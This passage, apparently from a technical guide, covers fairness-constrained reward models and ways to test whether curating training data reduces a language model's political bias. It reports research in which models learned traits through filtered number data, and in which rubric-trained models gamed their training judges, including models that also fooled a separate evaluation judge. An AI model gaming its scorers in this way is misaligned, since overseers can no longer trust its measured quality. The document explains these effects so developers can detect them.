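*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* adds fairness to the reward model's training objective. For each group $i$, let $q_i$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. Training solves

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \sum_{i \ge 2}\lambda_i\bigl(|q_1 - q_i| - \gamma_i\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the usual preference loss, $\gamma_i$ is the gap the developer will tolerate, and $\lambda_i$ is a penalty that adjusts during training. If $q$ is 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, and the tolerance is 0.02, the gap is 0.08 too large. The penalty keeps growing until the model reduces the gap.

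Comparing each group only with the first reduces the number of constraints from 45 to nine when there are ten groups. If each group is within 0.02 of the first, no two groups can differ by more than 0.04.

This version implements demographic parity. A second version, equalized odds, compares groups separately on the pairs the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. A third compares people who share another attribute, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer. The researchers trained all three on PRISM, a preference dataset that records people's demographics, and used the resulting reward models to choose answers on BBQ. The table shows the bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where 0 means no bias.

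| Model | Original language model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Within shared attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on the same questions fell by at most 1.3 points and rose for Phi-3. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so ordinary preference training might have produced some of the improvement.

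The constraint also doesn't detect bias in the labels themselves. It requires the model to agree with people's choices equally often for each group, even if those choices are prejudiced. If every label in the job experiment favoured the stereotype, a reward model that reproduced all of them would agree with the labels equally often for men and women, so it would satisfy the constraint. The method therefore addresses disparate bias more directly than preference bias. With Democrats and Republicans as the groups, it would make a scorer equally good at predicting what each party's supporters like, but it wouldn't ensure that the selected texts were balanced.

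### Traits that survive filtering

Even a perfect scorer can only reject what it can detect in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. After this training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

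The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or very closely related models. It mostly disappeared between different model families. It also did not appear when the student read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them.

A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a small parameter change $\Delta$ gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

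$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\bigl(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\bigr) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. The argument no longer holds if the two models start from different parameters, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons.

Self-consuming loops meet this condition because the generator and the student are versions of the same model. A model that leans right could in principle pass some of that lean to its successor through recipes or sports reports, even after a filter had removed all the political text. But Cloud and colleagues tested favourite animals and trees and a general tendency toward harmful answers, not political lean or attitudes toward groups of people. In a related result, training on Olmo 3's neutral-looking preference pairs increased sycophancy,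 which is also a different trait from political or group bias.

A direct test would give a generator a known political lean, have it write only non-political text, and compare the lean of students from the same model family with that of students from other families. Until someone runs this test on the models in question, a developer who retrains a model on its own output should measure the lean of both the model and its text.

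## Testing whether the curation worked

If a model is less biased after training on curated data, the curation may not be the reason. Fine-tuning on any news text, a change in the amount of data, or luck could have had the same effect. To tell these apart, the developer has to train several models that differ only in the step under test.

### Experimental arms

Six versions, or arms, of the news-writing experiment would distinguish between the main explanations. Every arm uses the same openings, number of texts, base model and training settings. The results in the last column are invented.

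| Arm | Text for each opening | Weights | Right-leaning share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | The generator's first continuation | Equal | 64% |
| Random selection | A random candidate from the pool | Equal | 63% |
| Selection only | The highest-scoring candidate | Equal | 59% |
| Weighting only | The same random candidate | By lean of opening | 60% |
| Both | The highest-scoring candidate | By lean of opening | 53% |
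| Human-written | The journalist's own continuation | Equal | 57% |

The fairest measure of the scorer's effect is the difference between the selection-only and random-selection arms. A random candidate from an ordinary pool should be no different, on average, from the first continuation, so those two arms should agree. If they don't, something other than the scorer changed the data. For instance, *From Constitutions to Control* told the generator how strongly to argue each side, so even a random pick from its pools would differ from the model's usual answers. If a minimum score removes whole prompts, the random arm should use only the prompts that remain.

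In this example, selection alone lowers the share by 4 points and weighting alone by 3, but together they lower it by 10. Such a result would support the explanation suggested earlier for Wang and colleagues' news results, that quotas need the similarity rule to work. The human-written arm shows the effect of fine-tuning on news by itself, but it isn't a neutral standard because journalists' articles also have a lean.

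Comparing the curated model with the untrained one is a poor substitute for these arms. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the untrained GPT-OSS could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer but its fine-tuned versions only 512, so some differences between them may come from the different limits. The comparisons between reward settings don't have this problem, because the researchers kept everything else the same, including the 500 general examples.

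The developer should write down what counts as success before seeing any results. Otherwise it's too easy to try five measures and report only the one that improved. One plausible set of thresholds is a 95% interval for the right-leaning share that lies wholly between 45% and 55%, a clear improvement over random selection, and a rise in refusals of no more than one percentage point on either side.

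### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for such comparisons. If a share $p$ comes from $n$ independent continuations, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a share near 50% and 1,000 continuations, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.1 points either way. The interval therefore fits between 45% and 55% only if the measured share is between 48.1% and 51.9%.

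A difference between two independent runs includes the errors of both. Its margin is $1.96 \times \sqrt{1.58^2 + 1.58^2}$, or 4.4 points, so the 4-point effect of selection in the table could be noise. The extra 3 points from combining the methods are much less certain, because that figure depends on four arms and its margin is about 6 points. Halving that margin would take about 4,000 openings per arm.

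Testing both models on the same openings helps a great deal. Some openings lead almost any model to the right, and this shared tendency cancels out when the developer compares the two continuations of each opening. Suppose the selection arm turns 100 openings from right to left and 60 from left to right, while the other 840 stay the same. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error is now

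$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.04^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

which gives a margin of 2.5 points instead of 4.3. The effect is now clearly above zero.

These formulas treat each opening as one observation. Five continuations of one opening, or five wordings of one question, are not five independent observations. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3.1 points would actually be between 5 and 8 points.

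Generating several continuations per opening still helps if the developer first averages their scores for each opening. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance. He advises against always taking the most probable token, which Wang and colleagues did in their final test, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

Kaplan's method also includes two checks on the test itself. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The second checks whether the test can detect a known difference. For this, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. For political lean, a developer could train models on sets that are 40%, 50% and 60% right-leaning and see whether the measured right lean rises with the share. If the test can't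 detect a 10-point change in the data, finding no effect of curation is weak evidence that there was none.

### Training seeds

A larger test can't remove the randomness of training. Two models trained on identical data can lean differently because the random seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, a comparison with one run per arm has a margin of error of 8.3 points, even with unlimited test openings. Five runs per arm reduce it to 3.7 points.

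Three points is a reasonable guess. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Gaps between groups can be even less stable. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seed. Results for Black speakers, the group the models served worst, varied over a range 2.7 times as wide as the interval a single run would give. Yahia and colleagues' comparison of ten seeds on CrowS-Pairs suggests similar instability for text.

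Six arms with five seeds each make 30 training runs, which is feasible for a small model but perhaps not for a large one. A developer who can't do them all should probably drop arms before seeds, keeping random selection and the full method. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds and reported both the spread and the direction of bias found in most runs, which seems a reasonable minimum. The developer should also generate new candidate pools for some of the runs, because changing only the training seed tests one curated dataset rather than the curation method.

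### A different judge and different topics

A judge model that helped choose the training data shouldn't also grade the trained model, which may have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues used the same detector of incoherent text to select continuations and to measure the finished model's quality, so their quality scores for the remedy should be trusted somewhat less.

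Phan and colleagues did separate the roles, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in training and GPT-5.5 for the main test. The table compares GPT-5.5's Sentiment Consistency scores with those of three other judges:

| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 56.6% | 59.8% | 45.2% |
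| Gain in points | 40.6 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 37.9% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

The training judge, Gemini, measured no larger gain than GPT-5.5 did, which is good evidence that the model didn't merely learn to match Gemini's preferences. Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, except where the change falls in the judge's blind spots. Here, switching judges changes the size of the gain, which ranges from 25 to 41 points, but not its direction. Phan and colleagues say that the judges rank the models in the same order, but they agree only on the top and bottom places. Among the six frontier models rescored, GPT-5.5 comes third when it grades itself and last when Gemini grades it.

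Other studies of models judging political content differ on how much the choice of judge matters. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges sorted about 22,900 responses into against, neutral and for, and any two of them agreed on only 61% to 72% of the responses. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, reached the same main conclusions with a second judge from another model family. Two people also rated 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores, a check small enough for most developers to copy.

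Disagreement between judges is most harmful when it varies by topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared three candidate judges and found that their disagreements clustered by language and topic. One judge applied the refusal scale backwards. An average over all topics could hide either problem.

Judges who agree with each other can also be wrong. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from different parts of the political spectrum, and their scores agreed closely (0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). A clearly left-leaning response scored 50 and a clearly right-leaning one scored −62, while a response meant to be balanced scored 15.5 on average. Either the judges shared a wrong idea of the centre or that response leaned left. One control response isn't enough to tell which, so a developer should use several dozen and have people from both parties approve them.

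The test topics need the same separation. *From Constitutions to Control* used separate questions for fitting the reward, training the model and testing it, and kept all versions of an example in the same set. The wording of the test questions should also vary. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 18% on Sentiment Consistency when Phan and colleagues asked it to "tell me how good" something is, and 71% when they asked it to argue the point.

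### When the model games the scorer

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how far a training score can diverge from real quality. They trained models on medical and science questions with rubric rewards and checked the results with a panel of three stronger judges. When the training judge was weak, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

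The stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. A political rubric that rewards mentioning the other side could similarly teach a model to add a stock sentence about critics to every answer.

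Mahmoud and colleagues ran one seed per setting and used reinforcement learning, which gives a model more chances to find such tricks than selection from fixed pools does. The check is still easy to adapt. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two judges score the same answers throughout training. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign, because a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. With fixed pools, the developer can compare arms instead. If the curation judge scores the selection arm 12 points above the random arm and an outside judge scores it only 4 points above, the other 8 points are suspect.

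*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes models that were trained against reasoning judges and learned to write answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the separate judge used for evaluation. This is the best reason to keep some human ratings, even if only a few.

### Side effects

The developer should check refusals first because they can make curation appear to have worked when it hasn't. Suppose a model gives 600 right-leaning answers to 1,000 requests. After curation, it declines 100 of those 600 requests and answers everything else as before. The right-leaning share of its answers falls from 60% to 500 / 900, or 55.6%, although no answer has become more balanced. The developer should report refusals for each side and keep all 1,000 requests in the denominator. Hedging can mislead in a similar but milder way. For example, the even-handedness prompt for Claude Opus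 4.7 raised Sentiment Consistency by 11.5 points but lowered Helpfulness Consistency by 11.9 points.

To test factual accuracy, someone has to check the claims in a sample of answers from each side. The checker needs to count errors per answer as well as per claim, because longer answers can contain more errors at the same rate per claim.

General ability needs its own test, and a stable score on it is weak evidence about bias. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic news, with each round continuing from the previous model, the right-leaning share rose by more than 15 points but the MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. Measuring a score near 70% to within 2 points takes about 2,000 questions. The scoring program can also add noise. In *From Constitutions to Control*, rescoring the same answers could move the instruction-following score by about two points until the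 researchers held the checker's random choices constant.

All of these tests are worth running with the model's reasoning both on and off. When it could reason before answering, one of Kaplan's models seemed unaffected by training data that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Nobody has shown this for political lean, but testing both ways takes little extra work.

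Diversity within each side is easy to lose. Half of a dataset can be right-leaning even if all of that half is about border security. The developer should compare the arms on the issues, arguments and sources that each side includes.

The last check is for bias that nobody targeted, such as a gender gap that widens after political curation. An overall average detects such bias poorly. Kaplan's preliminary score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them had clearly shifted. Testing everything separately risks false alarms, since 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A sensible compromise is to name a few axes in advance and retest any unexpected shift on other axes with new prompts.

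### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean falls while refusals rise | The model avoids one side's requests | Count refusals by side, with every request in the denominator |
| Random selection helps as much as the scorer | The pools or the fine-tuning caused the change | Compare the pools with uncurated text |
| Only the curation judge sees an improvement | The model learned that judge's quirks | Blind human ratings and a judge from another family |
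| The data is balanced but the model still leans | The base model's lean outweighs the new data | Train on known doses of each side |
| Lean improves only on the training topics | The model learned particular positions | Widen the training topics and test on new ones |
| The average is near 50% but single issues are far from it | Opposite leans cancel out | Report each issue separately |
| The improvement appears in one run only | Random variation in training | Add seeds and generate new pools |
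| Answers grow longer and contain more errors | The rubric rewards coverage | Compare whole answers without the rubric |
| One side's answers become repetitive | Heavy weights on a few texts | Effective sample size, then new candidates |
| A group gap shrinks while accuracy falls | The model got worse for everyone | Accuracy for each group |
| Lean returns when reasoning is off | Reasoning masks the lean | Test every arm in both modes |
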